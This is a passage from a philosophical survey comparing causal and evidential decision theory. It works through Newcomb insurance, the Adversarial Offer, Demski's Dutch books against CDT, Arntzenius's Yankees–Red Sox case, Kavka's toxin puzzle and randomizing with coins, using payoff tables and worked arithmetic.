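If she could choose a whole plan, the best one according to CDT would be to toss the coin and bet "wrong". The opaque box is then as likely to be empty as full, and the plan is worth $75. If she has to decide one stage at a time, she can settle on taking one box, foresee that she will bet "right", and expect close to $125 from a nearly perfect predictor.

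Whether the box is full or empty, tossing the coin and betting "wrong" is at least as good as the other strategy. If the box is full, it averages $125, the same as the other strategy pays. If the box is empty, it averages $25, while the other strategy loses $75. But someone who controls both stages can't settle on taking one box. As soon as she expects to take one box, she expects it to be full, and then taking two boxes and betting "wrong" would pay $175. A predictor can foresee that she won't settle on one box. If her later bet is out of her hands, she doesn't have that alternative, so she can keep her intention to take one box and the predictor can rely on it.

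An agent who could fix her second-stage bet in advance should therefore decline, though Ahmed thinks such binding changes the problem. In the earlier cases, binding helped because it stopped the agent from taking the extra $1,000. Here, being able to bind herself to a bet would give her a new way to exploit a favourable prediction, which would make that prediction less likely.

The $125 depends on using the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, which recommends the best of the choices that support themselves. Here that is taking one box. Taking both boxes and betting "right" also supports itself, as does being undecided between one box and two. A version that permitted any choice that supports itself would therefore also let her leave with $25.

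### Neal's argument that nobody could run the problem

In his August 2026 paper, Neal objects that Newcomb insurance may not be a possible problem. Even a predictor with records of people who knew they would have to bet might not be reliable enough, because it has to be right more than 75% of the time for betting "right" to be attractive. If the records don't allow that, the predictor could change the odds so that a lower reliability would be enough, but people might then choose differently, and it would need new records. In the worst case, this would repeat until the predictor was no better than a coin toss. But Neal thinks it is easy to imagine a group of people for whom the setup would work. His main objection concerns what the agent can believe about her own case.

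He considers an agent who wants to pick one of the two undominated strategies and is confident that she will carry it out. Both end in a bet on "wrong", so she only has to choose between one box and two. Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time. If she leans strongly towards taking both boxes, p approaches 0.2, and taking both is worth about $15, compared with $75 for taking one. If she leans strongly towards taking one, p approaches 0.8, and taking both is worth about $135. She is in the same unstable position as someone who has made a large even-money bet that the prediction is wrong.

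Neal supposes that the rules forbid her from tossing a coin or using a mental substitute, such as adding up the digits of her phone number. To see how she would decide, he imagines a display showing "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. When a hidden timer runs out, the number on the display becomes her choice. A bell rings ten minutes before the end, so she knows the time is coming but not the exact second.

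While the display shows "2", she becomes more confident that she will take both boxes, so taking one starts to look better and she presses the button. While it shows "1", the reverse happens and she presses again. Her credences stay close to the point where she is indifferent, so she keeps pressing. In Ahmed's version, the display shows "1" about half the time. Neal also considers a version with some money in the transparent box. With $40 there and a reliability of 0.9, the display would show "1" a quarter of the time. Her final choice depends on exactly when the timer stops, so she has randomized by following CDT, despite the rules.

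If nobody can predict when she will press the button, her choice is independent of the prediction, and the chance that the prediction is right is a weighted average of p and 1 − p. With b dollars in the transparent box, she is indifferent when p is 1/2 − b/200. If b is less than 50, p and 1 − p are both below 0.75, so she can't believe that the predictor is reliable enough to make "right" a good bet. If the transparent box is empty, p is 1/2, so the prediction has exactly a one-half chance of being right.

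Putting more than $50 in the transparent box would remove the instability, but also the puzzle. Taking both boxes and betting "right" would then pay more in both columns than taking one box and betting "wrong". CDT and EDT would both recommend betting "right", but CDT would recommend taking both boxes and EDT only one, much as in Newcomb's problem.

Neal concludes that the predictor would have to foresee each of her button presses, which might depend on an uncomfortable chair or a passing thought about dinner. He believes only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could do this, even with a reliability of only 0.8. He wonders whether similar reasoning would rule out other unstable problems, such as the Adversarial Offer, in which a seller predicts which boxes a customer will buy.

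The argument works best against people who choose whole strategies. A sophisticated chooser doesn't vacillate, because her first inclination reinforces itself, and a predictor with good records could be right about her far more than 75% of the time. Neal anticipates this and argues that a problem designed to test CDT must also work for people who apply CDT to strategies, as many participants will. But if Schwarz is right, those people are misapplying the theory, because they treat a later bet as something they control now. Ahmed's argument about dominated sequences requires only the sophisticated chooser.

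Neal also has some doubts about her. Her choice depends on what she happened to believe before she had thought much about it, and he suspects, without developing the point, that further reflection would upset her decision. Schwarz's rule of taking the best choice that supports itself would remove this worry, because it selects one box whatever her first impressions were.

### When the predictor simulates her

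Neal then asks what CDT would recommend if the predictor did simulate the agent. As in his treatment of Newcomb's problem, she can't tell whether she is the real participant or a conscious simulation, and she wants the real participant to get as much money as possible either way. He gives each possibility a probability of one half.

Her payoff now depends on what her counterpart does, meaning the simulation if she is real and the real participant if she is simulated. Averaging over the two possibilities gives:

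| Her strategy | Counterpart: one box, "right" | Counterpart: one box, "wrong" | Counterpart: two boxes, "right" | Counterpart: two boxes, "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, "right" | $125 | $100 | −$25 | $50 |
| One box, "wrong" | $100 | $75 | $50 | $125 |
| Two boxes, "right" | −$25 | $50 | $25 | $0 |
| Two boxes, "wrong" | $50 | $125 | $0 | −$25 |

The $50 at the end of the top row, for example, is the average of two outcomes. If she is real, the simulation took both boxes, so her one box is empty and she loses her bet, for a total of −$75. If she is the simulation, her choice fills the box, and the real participant takes both boxes, bets "wrong" and gets $175.

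Her counterpart will almost certainly make the same decision as she does, so under EDT she compares the payoffs on the diagonal and picks one box and "right", for about $125. Under CDT, she checks whether each strategy is still best when she expects her counterpart to follow it too. Only one box and "right" passes, because its diagonal payoff is the highest in its column. For each of the other three strategies, another entry in the column is higher. She therefore chooses the same strategy under CDT as under EDT, and has no reason to change her bet at the second stage.

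If the transparent box contains money, Neal also needs a rule for choosing between stable states. When it contains $40, an agent who randomizes between taking one box and two, and always bets "wrong", also has no reason to change. That state is worth only $99.50, so Neal rejects it in favour of taking one box and betting "right". This rule resembles Schwarz's preference for the best choice that supports itself, and it does not depend on simulation.

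The earlier parts of Neal's argument don't depend on his view of simulated people either. Even if no machine could ever be conscious, the predictor would still need records of people who expect to bet, and the instability and the effective randomizing would be the same. Only the recommendation of about $125 depends on that view, and quite heavily.

Suppose the agent expects her counterpart to take one box and bet "right", and she considers taking both boxes and betting "wrong". If she is real, switching gains her $50. If she is the simulation, switching empties the box and leaves the real participant with −$75 instead of $125, a loss of $200. If her credence that she is the simulation is c, switching has an expected gain of 50(1 − c) dollars and an expected loss of 200c dollars, so she should stay with one box only if c is above 0.2. In the standard problem, a credence of about one in a thousand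 was enough to favour one-boxing. Here, someone who thought it 10% likely that she was simulated would want to switch, and the instability would return. It would also return for someone who accepted Neal's credence of one half but who, if simulated, would care less than a quarter as much about the real participant's money as about her own.

If simulations aren't conscious, c is zero. A predictor with a good enough simulation might still foresee the button presses. Schwarz calculates that an agent choosing between whole strategies would then have reason to change her mind unless she was sure to bet "right" but evenly undecided between one box and two. That state is worth about $75 to her if the predictor is nearly perfect.

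Schwarz also recommends that an agent who decides in stages take one box and bet on "right", for about the same $125, and his argument doesn't require conscious simulations. But on his account, taking two boxes and betting on "wrong" would still have paid $50 more. Neal claims that nobody can say this of his agent. That is true while she doesn't know whether she is the real participant or a simulation, since switching might have emptied the box. If she later learned that she was the real participant, she could say that she would have had $175 by switching.

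Neal himself is uneasy about the simulated version. If an agent keeps changing her mind, this could magnify even the smallest error in a simulation of her, so the copy would have to be almost perfect. He wonders whether a copy that can't diverge from her would be a separate conscious being. If it weren't, the prediction would in a sense no longer come before her choice.

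## Bookmakers who predict their customers

In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner misses the million but leaves with $1,000, and nobody profits from her. The predictor couldn't profit by charging for entry either, because she expects the opaque box to be empty and won't pay more than about $1,000 to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes trades that do take money from followers of causal decision theory, although they could refuse to trade and lose nothing.

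### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers a buyer two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. He may buy one or neither, but not both. Yesterday she predicted what he would do, and she put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy B1, only B2 contains money, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes do. They both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he has no coin or other random device that she can't predict. After subtracting the price, his payoffs are:

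| | Seller expected B1 | Seller expected B2 | Seller expected no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| He buys B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| He buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The box he buys contains money only if her prediction was wrong. This happens a quarter of the time, so the box is worth $0.75 on average, $0.25 less than he pays for it. Under EDT, he should therefore keep his dollar.

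CDT tells him to value each box by his present credence that it is full, because he can't affect what she did yesterday. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that she expected him to buy B1, B2 or nothing. B1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and B2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since the three credences add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one must be 0.5 or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1. So whatever his credences are, some purchase seems to gain him at least $0.50, and CDT tells him to buy.

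For example, suppose he is 60% confident that she expected him to buy B1, 30% that she expected B2, and 10% that she expected no purchase. He thinks B2 has a 70% chance of being full, which makes it worth $2.10, so he buys it. His purchase is new evidence about her prediction. He now thinks B2 has only a 25% chance of being full, and he would gladly sell it back for the dollar he paid.

He can foresee this regret but can't escape it by choosing differently. If he is sure that he will buy B1, he should think that B2 is full with probability at least 0.75, so he prefers B2. If he is sure that he will buy nothing, both boxes seem worth more than their price. Like the man in Death in Damascus, he has reason to change his mind whatever he settles on, but here he also loses money on average.

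### Paying to avoid the offer

The $0.25 is only an average, and CDT and EDT disagree partly about how to calculate such averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a Dutch book, a series of trades that the customer accepts one by one and that together lose him money whatever happens.

They make one by adding a choice before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers the buyer the chance to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She doesn't try to predict what he will do on Monday, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. Selling him a box and then offering to take it back for a small fee might not work, because he might not buy the box if he knows he will return it.

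He could refuse on both days and lose nothing. But if he follows CDT, he knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday and that it will probably be empty. Since he isn't yet choosing a box, he forecasts his purchase as an onlooker would and expects to lose $0.25. Paying $0.20 is better than that, so he pays and is certain to lose money.

Oesterheld and Conitzer have an outside predictor fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside, which avoids the possible objection that the seller unfairly knows more than the buyer. They also point out that someone who followed EDT on Monday, but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday, would pay the fee too. They attribute the trouble to Tuesday's purchase rather than Monday's reasoning.

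Being able to bind himself would help a causal reasoner only if he could do it before Sunday's prediction, when he would pay up to $0.25 to commit to buying nothing. If he could bind himself only on Monday, the prediction would already be fixed, and the same reasoning that leads him to buy a box on Tuesday would lead him to commit to buying one. He would save the $0.20 fee but lose $0.25 on average.

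### Can a causal reasoner avoid the loss?

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate, which weakens the objection a defender of CDT might raise that nobody could predict a causal reasoner well enough. If she is right 55% of the time about which box he buys, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. He values at least one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is full only 45% of the time, so it is worth about $0.95 on average. People are often this predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that predicts its opponents' moves in rock-paper-scissors. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

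Neal's argument about Newcomb insurance suggests a better version of this defence. A causal buyer who keeps changing his mind might end up with whichever box he favours when time runs out. If the seller can't foresee that moment, she is right only half the time, and he makes an average of $0.50 per purchase. But if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can run the program and see which box it buys. Anyone who insists that causal reasoners must be unpredictable would have to say that no such program can follow CDT.

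The buyer might also ask to toss a coin. If the seller couldn't predict the toss, the buyer would get a full box at least half the time. But a buyer who follows CDT never strictly prefers the toss, because he values it at the average of the two boxes, and one box is always at least as good as that. He would toss the coin only if the boxes seemed equally good, and even then he might break the tie predictably instead, such as by alphabetical order.

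Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who watches for coin tosses and empties both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin now causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT recommends against it, and the buyer chooses without the coin and loses as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that spotting a coin toss is less realistic than predicting a choice. The seller must react to the toss itself. If she instead left the boxes empty when she predicted a toss, the buyer might believe that she had predicted one, and CDT could then recommend not buying.

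Another defense of CDT is that it isn't meant for such cases, just as nobody judges a car by how it drives underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unattractive because the Adversarial Offer is so similar to Newcomb's problem, which CDT's supporters use to distinguish their theory from its rivals. People would also still want a theory that gave good advice to predictable agents.

A more serious defence is that the loss in the opt-out version is real but doesn't show anything wrong with CDT. CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem, because the agent loses her influence over the opaque box, and few people think this change refutes the theory. EDT's advice changes for a similar reason once the agent has seen inside transparent boxes.

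Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer learns nothing about it overnight. The only change is that he forecasts his purchase on Monday and chooses it on Tuesday. Schwarz accepted this kind of difference in his reply to Ahmed, when he argued that an agent should treat her later acts like another person's. If that is right, the buyer is no more foolish on Monday than a wife who pays $0.20 to keep her husband away from an offer that will cost them $0.25. Oesterheld and Conitzer use such a couple, who share a bank account and a decision theory, to challenge attempts to repair CDT.

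The repair they have in mind is to evaluate whole plans and follow the one CDT would have chosen at the start. Refusing on both days leaves the buyer $0.20 better off than opting out, so he never opts out. But buying a box still looks like the best plan, so he loses $0.25 on average. It is also unclear what the wife should do under this rule, since she makes only one of the two decisions.

The rule's recommendation also depends on when the problem begins. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's two boxes on Saturday. If the problem begins on Thursday, she should one-box, because a commitment made then could have influenced the scan. If nobody had offered her the peppermint, the problem would begin on Saturday and she should two-box.

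Another proposal requires a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that CDT still recommends it once the agent is sure of making it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem passes this test, but none of the buyer's three options does. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, suggests that a causal reasoner should instead adjust her credences about her own act until CDT gives her no reason to adjust them further. The buyer would then end up with a credence of one half in taking B1 and one half in taking B2. Arntzenius is inclined to treat such credences as opinions about what she will do, rather than as the use of a random device. On that view, the buyer still takes a particular box, and the seller may have predicted which one.

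The repair that seems to work best is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single credence for each possibility. He might consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. He then buys nothing on Tuesday, so he has no reason to pay on Monday. He would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing dominates. The drawback is that he turns down two roughly complementary bets, when a buyer with precise credences would always accept at least one of them.

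Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the Adversarial Offer is "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". They leave open whether to modify the theory, perhaps with imprecise probabilities, or to give up the dominance reasoning behind two-boxing.

### Bets placed before and during the choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme depends on someone predicting the customer. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an Alignment Forum post, Abram Demski argues that a bookmaker can profit using only what the customer already believes.

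His original example adds two bets to Death in Damascus. The man thinks he is equally likely to go to either town, so under CDT he gives himself an even chance of escaping Death. While he is choosing, the bookmaker offers him a ticket that costs 1 unit of utility (a measure of how much he values an outcome) and pays 3 if he survives. He values the ticket at 1.5, so he buys it. Once he has chosen his town, he is sure that Death is waiting there. The bookmaker then offers him half a unit if he promises to pay 3 if he survives, and he accepts because he doesn't expect to pay. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he loses half a unit whether he lives or dies.

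He can foresee the second trade when he considers the first, but he still buys the ticket. The bookmaker will offer the second trade whether or not he does, so buying the ticket still seems to gain him half a unit.

One reader objected that such bets can change the decision they are about. In the reader's example, an agent chooses between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10, and would go right only if a cosmic ray disrupted her thinking. Being hit by the ray is worth a further −1,000. CDT values going right at −10, while EDT values it at −1,010 because going right would be a sign that the ray had hit her.

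To profit from this difference, the bookmaker has to get her to go right. He could charge her 1 for a bet that pays 12 if she goes right and is unharmed. But that bet makes going right worth +1 to her, which gives her an ordinary reason to do it. Going right is then no longer a sign of a cosmic ray, so the disagreement he hoped to exploit disappears.

Demski's revised argument from 2020 reverses the order of the trades. The bookmaker sells the agent a contract just before she decides and offers to buy it back for half the price while she is deciding. The contract takes effect only if she performs a particular act, and he designs it so that its value under CDT is zero when she considers that act.

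For example, suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right nine times in ten and the agent is 5% confident that she will one-box. Her credence that the opaque box is full is then 0.14, so CDT values one-boxing at $140,000, while EDT values it at $900,000. The bookmaker offers a contract that pays her $860 if she one-boxes and finds the million, costs her $140 if she one-boxes and finds nothing, and is void if she takes both boxes.

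Before she starts to decide, she forecasts her choice like any other event. She thinks there is a 5% chance that she will one-box and, if she does, a 90% chance that she will find the million. The contract is therefore worth 0.05 × (0.9 × $860 − 0.1 × $140) = $38 to her, and she pays $20 for it. While she is deciding, the bookmaker offers her $10 to take it back. If she considers two-boxing, the contract is void and worth nothing. If she considers one-boxing, its value under CDT depends on her credence of 0.14 that the million is there, and 0.14 × $860 − 0.86 × $140 is also zero. Either way, she should take the $10 according to CDT, which leaves her with a loss of $10.

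These bets don't give her a reason to change her choice, because one-boxing could gain her at most $860 on the contract and she would give up $1,000 to get it. Demski argues more generally that a contract worth nothing at the moment of choice shouldn't favour any act, and that the bookmaker can make the stakes as small as he likes. Demski concedes that this isn't fully convincing, since different laws of probability might apply to acts that the agent can influence. Spohn and Levi would press this objection, since they deny that a deliberating agent has betting rates for her own acts.

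She might object that, between the two trades, she learned which act she was going to choose. Demski replies that she sells the contract back whichever act she considers. If she can tell beforehand that nothing she might learn would make her keep it, she shouldn't have bought it.

The 5% is harder to defend. If she follows CDT and knows it, she should be certain she will take both boxes, and the contract is then worthless to her from the start. CDT and EDT also agree about what two-boxing is worth to someone who is certain to do it. The bookmaker can exploit a disagreement only if it is about an act she thinks she might perform, and his profit shrinks as that act becomes less likely.

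She may think there is a 5% chance that she will take one box by mistake, without stopping to sell the contract. If the predictor foresees such mistakes as well as deliberate choices, the contract gains her $740 on average when she slips, after subtracting the $20. The other 95% of the time, she loses $10. Buying the contract was then a good investment, and she faces no sure loss. Demski answers that CDT is supposed to give good advice to everyone, including people who sometimes fail to follow it, and that here it advises her to complete a losing pair of trades. His argument is stronger in Death in Damascus, where CDT itself prevents the man from being certain of what he will do.

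Demski thinks his argument supports a weaker claim than that EDT is right. The claim is that, at least for acts an agent might perform, the value she expects an act to cause should equal the value she expects given that she performs it. In Newcomb's problem that would mean valuing one-boxing at $900,000, which someone who thinks only physical causes matter will not accept.

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) replies to Adam Elga's challenge to CDT, which compares two bets on the laws of nature. In both, a woman is very confident of a deterministic theory of physics. In the first, she wins a prize if she raises her hand and the theory is true, or if she keeps it down and the theory is false, so it seems that she should raise it. The second involves a complete description of the distant past which, together with the theory, implies that she will raise her hand. She gets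 a million if the description is true and an extra thousand if she keeps her hand down, so CDT tells her to keep it down. Elga proves that no single set of probabilities supports both choices for prizes of every size, if she rules out combinations of act and past that contradict the theory even while supposing that she performs one act or the other. Fusco accepts the proof but denies that she must use the same probabilities in both problems. Thinking about different prizes can change how likely she is to raise her hand, which is evidence about the past. In Fusco's illustration, someone who starts out 75% confident that she will stay in Hoboken can rationally stay there when one predictor has set the prizes and take the bus to Secaucus when another has.

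### The Yankees and the Red Sox

A predictor can also make EDT expensive to follow. In a case from Arntzenius, Mary must bet on each of a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she knows that the Yankees win 90% of them. The left half of this table shows her payoffs according to who wins the game, and the right half shows the same payoffs according to whether she wins her bet:

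| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | She wins her bet | She loses her bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She bets on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 | $1 | −$2 |
| She bets on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 | $2 | −$1 |

Without a predictor, both theories recommend betting on the Yankees. This gains her $0.70 on average, while betting on the Red Sox loses her $0.70. But just before she places each bet, an infallible predictor of her bets and of the games tells her whether she will win or lose.

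If Mary follows EDT and hears that she will win her bet, she compares the payoffs in the third column and bets on the Red Sox, because she would win $2 instead of $1. If she hears that she will lose, she compares the payoffs in the last column and again bets on the Red Sox, because she would lose $1 instead of $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses $0.70 per game on average. A follower of CDT ignores the announcement because her bet can't affect the game, and she keeps betting on the Yankees. In Meacham's version there are ten games, so the follower of EDT loses $7 on average and the follower of CDT gains $7.

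Arntzenius uses this case to answer the question of why two-boxers aren't rich. The causal bettor predictably does better here, so neither theory always makes its followers richer.

His description of the causal bettor depends on his assumption, in a footnote, that she has no credences about which bet she will place. Suppose instead that she is sure she will bet on the Yankees. If the predictor then tells her that she will lose, she can infer that the Red Sox will win, so under CDT she should bet on them. But if she becomes sure that she will bet on the Red Sox, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win. She is then in the same unstable position as the buyer with his two boxes. Whether she can count on her $7 therefore depends partly on the dispute about credences in one's own acts.

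Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Ahmed and Huw Price's 2012 reply to Arntzenius in support of the view that an agent's perspective should change when she loses evidential influence over something. Before an infallible predictor tells Mary the result of her bet, betting on the Yankees is good evidence that she will win. Afterwards, neither choice is evidence about whether she will win, so she can only make the most of a win or limit a loss.

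An evidential bettor could add that the totals compare people who mostly heard different announcements. Most Yankees bettors hear that they will win, and most Red Sox bettors hear that they will lose. Among people who hear the same announcement, Red Sox bettors always do $1 better. Two-boxers make much the same argument about people whose opaque boxes have the same contents. An evidential theorist can use this argument here and reject it in Newcomb's problem, because Mary has heard the announcement, while Newcomb's agent can't see into the box.

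Meacham points out that an evidential bettor who can bind herself avoids the loss. Before the predictor speaks, she commits to betting on the Yankees in every game and expects to gain $7, as the causal bettor does. The commitment raises her expected return by $14 over the series, so she should be willing to pay up to $14 for it. Under the Binding Principle, her losses without the commitment would not count against EDT.

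Mary doesn't need to bind herself if she can avoid hearing the predictor. She would pay up to $1.40 a game for earplugs, because she gains $0.70 on average with them and loses $0.70 without them. At a price of $1.30, she would still lose $0.60 per game on average, although she could have heard the announcement, bet on the Yankees anyway and kept the $1.30. Her payment looks much like the causal buyer's $0.20 fee. But Mary can at least say that hearing the announcement would change her evidence, whereas the buyer's evidence about the boxes stays the same from Monday to Tuesday.

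### What a loss to a bookmaker shows

A causal reasoner can dispute whether the buyer of B1 or B2 made a bad choice, since the two theories calculate its expected payoff differently. But once he has paid, the buyer agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. If he accepted the offer a thousand times and she remained 75% accurate, he would lose about $250. He also can't say, as Lewis says of two-boxers, that he never had a choice about the money, because he could have kept his dollar.

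He can still correctly say that at least one box always contained $3, so there was always a better act than refusing. But he can't identify that box, because the seller has probably anticipated any reasoning that leads him to it. It seems reasonable to expect a theory to let him take this into account before he pays. The case against CDT is therefore strong for anyone who accepts that the seller can predict him.

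The certain loss in the opt-out version makes it no more convincing than the single offer it is built on. Arntzenius describes a customer who will pay 10 cents today to change a future order from orange juice to coffee, and another 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. If she foresees both payments, she can refuse to make the first, though Arntzenius still finds such foreseeable changes of preference worrying. For the buyer of boxes, foresight makes the loss certain, since he pays on Monday only because he knows what he will do on Tuesday. Given that knowledge, he is right to pay the $0.20. The mistake, if there is one, is in Tuesday's purchase, which the single offer also involves.

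Mary's losses are weaker evidence against EDT because she has to bet on every game. If she could decline, she would do so whenever the predictor announced a loss, and would bet only when she was sure to win. In the Adversarial Offer, a causal reasoner loses money even though he is free to decline, so anyone who can predict him has a motive to seek him out. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this matters in practice, because a two-boxer could otherwise dismiss Newcomb's problem as something she will never face.

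Bookmakers can exploit EDT too. In 2015, Conitzer himself published a Dutch book against evidential reasoners in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where an agent may wake more than once without remembering the earlier occasions. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, takes Newcomb's problem to support CDT and some of Ahmed's examples to support EDT, and concludes that getting all the cases right requires a new theory. A loss to a bookmaker can show that a theory gives bad advice in a particular case, but choosing between the two theories would also require comparing the cases in which each loses.

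## Rules that exclude commitments, bets and coin flips

Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that the buyer in their Adversarial Offer has no random device that the seller can't predict. Other authors add similar rules to their problems, often in a footnote. They forbid the agent to toss a coin or sign a contract, or they stipulate that she cares only about the money on offer. Without such rules, the agent could often avoid the choice the author wants to ask about.

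### Keeping the two theories apart

Neal lists thirteen conditions for a proper Newcomb problem, and two of them limit what the agent may care about. She must care only about how much money she gets, and only the money from "a single episode" counts. She must not care how a later predictor will see her, what other participants receive or how rich the predictor is. Neal thinks this probably means that nobody can take part twice.

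These conditions exclude the side bets that people make with their reputations or their future resolve. On a natural reading, they also exclude the penalty contract, because the $2,000 she might owe her neighbour isn't part of what she gets from the boxes.

One reason to exclude the contract is that CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing once she has signed it, so her choice can't help anyone decide between them. Neal notes that Ahmed and the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez both think the two theories must recommend different choices in a Newcomb problem.

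An author could instead allow the contract and put $3,000 in the transparent box. After the penalty, two-boxing would again pay $1,000 more whatever the prediction, and the theories would disagree as before. Neal similarly notes that if people don't value every dollar equally, an author can adjust the sums until the differences in value are right. Excluding the contract therefore simplifies the arithmetic without ruling out a solution to the original problem.

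This reason doesn't cover every contract. If the neighbour offers one after the predictor has filled the boxes, CDT recommends refusing it even if it is free, while EDT can recommend signing. This is a new disagreement between the theories, so the only reason an author can give for excluding the contract is that it raises a separate question.

### Paying for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) makes the forbidden moves part of the story. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and if she has it, the money reaches her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She can then change her mind and keep the money.

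She first thinks of intending to drink and changing her mind after midnight. But someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she give herself a separate reason to drink, and he has several ideas:

- She could promise to drink, choosing someone who would never release her from the promise.
- She could sign a legal agreement to give everything she owns, including the million, to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink.
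- She could hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink.

Her daughter, a lawyer, has read the billionaire's contract and says it forbids "such external incentives". It also forbids other gimmicks, such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or forgetting the main facts of the situation. A promise to herself might help if she took pride in never releasing herself from one, but she doesn't.

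The son's ideas would all change the payoffs of drinking. Suppose she would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. Without them, drinking in the afternoon leaves her the equivalent of $10,000 worse off, whether or not the billionaire has paid her. If she has won the million and signed the agreement about the political party, she loses at least $1,000,000 by refusing to drink, so drinking leaves her at least $990,000 better off. She could then intend to drink as easily as people intend to go to the dentist. But Kavka asked whether she could intend to drink when she had no reason to do it, and the agreement gives her a reason.

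(The agreement has a weakness that the hitman doesn't. If she has no savings and the scanner finds no intention, she has nothing to forfeit and no reason to drink. It therefore works only if she expects to win, rather like a bet that the prediction is right.)

Excluding hypnosis and forgetting needs a different justification, because neither changes the consequences of drinking for her. Kavka argues that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, so people can't intend whatever they like any more than they can believe whatever they like. An intention implanted by a hypnotist wouldn't be evidence against this, since she wouldn't have formed it by considering her reasons.

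Kavka also considers a move that a one-boxer might try. Remembering Newcomb's problem, she looks for evidence that earlier participants won the million only when they went on to drink. Her nephew, a private investigator, finds that she is the first to receive the offer or, in an alternative version, that past winners drank less often than past losers. A more favourable record would hardly have helped, because by the afternoon she will know whether she has the money. She will then be like someone who can see into both of Newcomb's boxes, and EDT won't recommend drinking either.

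### A coin in front of the two boxes

A coin toss can make the predictor less reliable. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about people who make up their own minds, but one agent waits until it has filled the boxes, then tosses a fair coin and chooses according to the result. The prediction about her has only an even chance of being right. If one participant in a hundred did this, the predictor's overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 89.6%, but that figure would not show how accurate it is about someone who tosses a coin.

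She also can't work out what the toss is worth without knowing how the predictor treats people it expects to toss coins. Nozick specified in the first endnote of his 1969 paper that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects her to "consciously randomize" her choice. This rule applies to someone who tosses a coin, and also to someone who decides to take one box if the next thing she happens to see is blue and both boxes otherwise.

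Under Nozick's rule, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees a coin toss. Tossing a fair coin then yields only $500 on average, so a follower of EDT takes one box without tossing. A follower of CDT ignores the rule when deciding whether to toss, because a toss now can't empty a box that the predictor filled earlier. They still don't toss, because tossing gives up half the $1,000 on average compared with taking both boxes.

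Neal shows that randomizing can also reveal the prediction to the agent. In his example, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell which group each participant belongs to and always predicts the likelier choice, so it is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But an agent who knows that she has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 can infer that the opaque box is full. She is then certain that the prediction is right if she one-boxes and wrong if she two-boxes, whereas Neal's conditions require her credence that it is right to be 0.8 in both cases. As long as she remains sure of her inference, she should, according to both theories, take both boxes rather than randomize.

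Neal considers a weaker condition for such cases, which requires the agent's credence that the prediction is right to equal R only before she knows her device's outcome. She meets this condition, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson prefers to let the agent toss her coin. In Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a student asks why she can't escape the paradox by flipping one. Aaronson's answer is that the predictor can work out the probability p that she will one-box, and put the million in the box with the same probability p. There are then four possible results:

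- With probability p², she takes one box and it is full, so she gets M.
- With probability p(1 − p), she takes both boxes and the opaque one is full, so she gets M + K.
- With probability (1 − p)², she takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty, so she gets K.
- With probability p(1 − p), she takes one box and it is empty, so she gets nothing.

Her average payoff simplifies to pM + (1 − p)K. With the usual prizes, each extra percentage point of p adds $9,990, so the best value is p = 1, which means one-boxing for certain. As Neal points out, EDT recommends this, while CDT recommends p = 0. For CDT, changing p can't change what is already in the box, and any chance of one-boxing only risks losing the $1,000, so the two theories disagree just as they did without the coin.

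Aaronson's variant keeps the disagreement but allows the predictor to make mistakes. The prediction is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only one half for a fair coin. Aaronson had given the same answer earlier in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, where a reader objected that a coin would defeat a predictor that was supposed to be 100% accurate. He replied that the predictor doesn't need to foresee how the coin lands, as long as it can make the chooser's average payoff depend on p in this way.

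Neal mentions another possibility, which is to count a prediction of one-boxing as correct whenever p is at least one half. But a predictor that filled the box on this basis would be easy to exploit. Suppose it always knows the agent's value of p, and she uses a device that makes her one-box with probability 0.51. Her average payoff depends on the rule:

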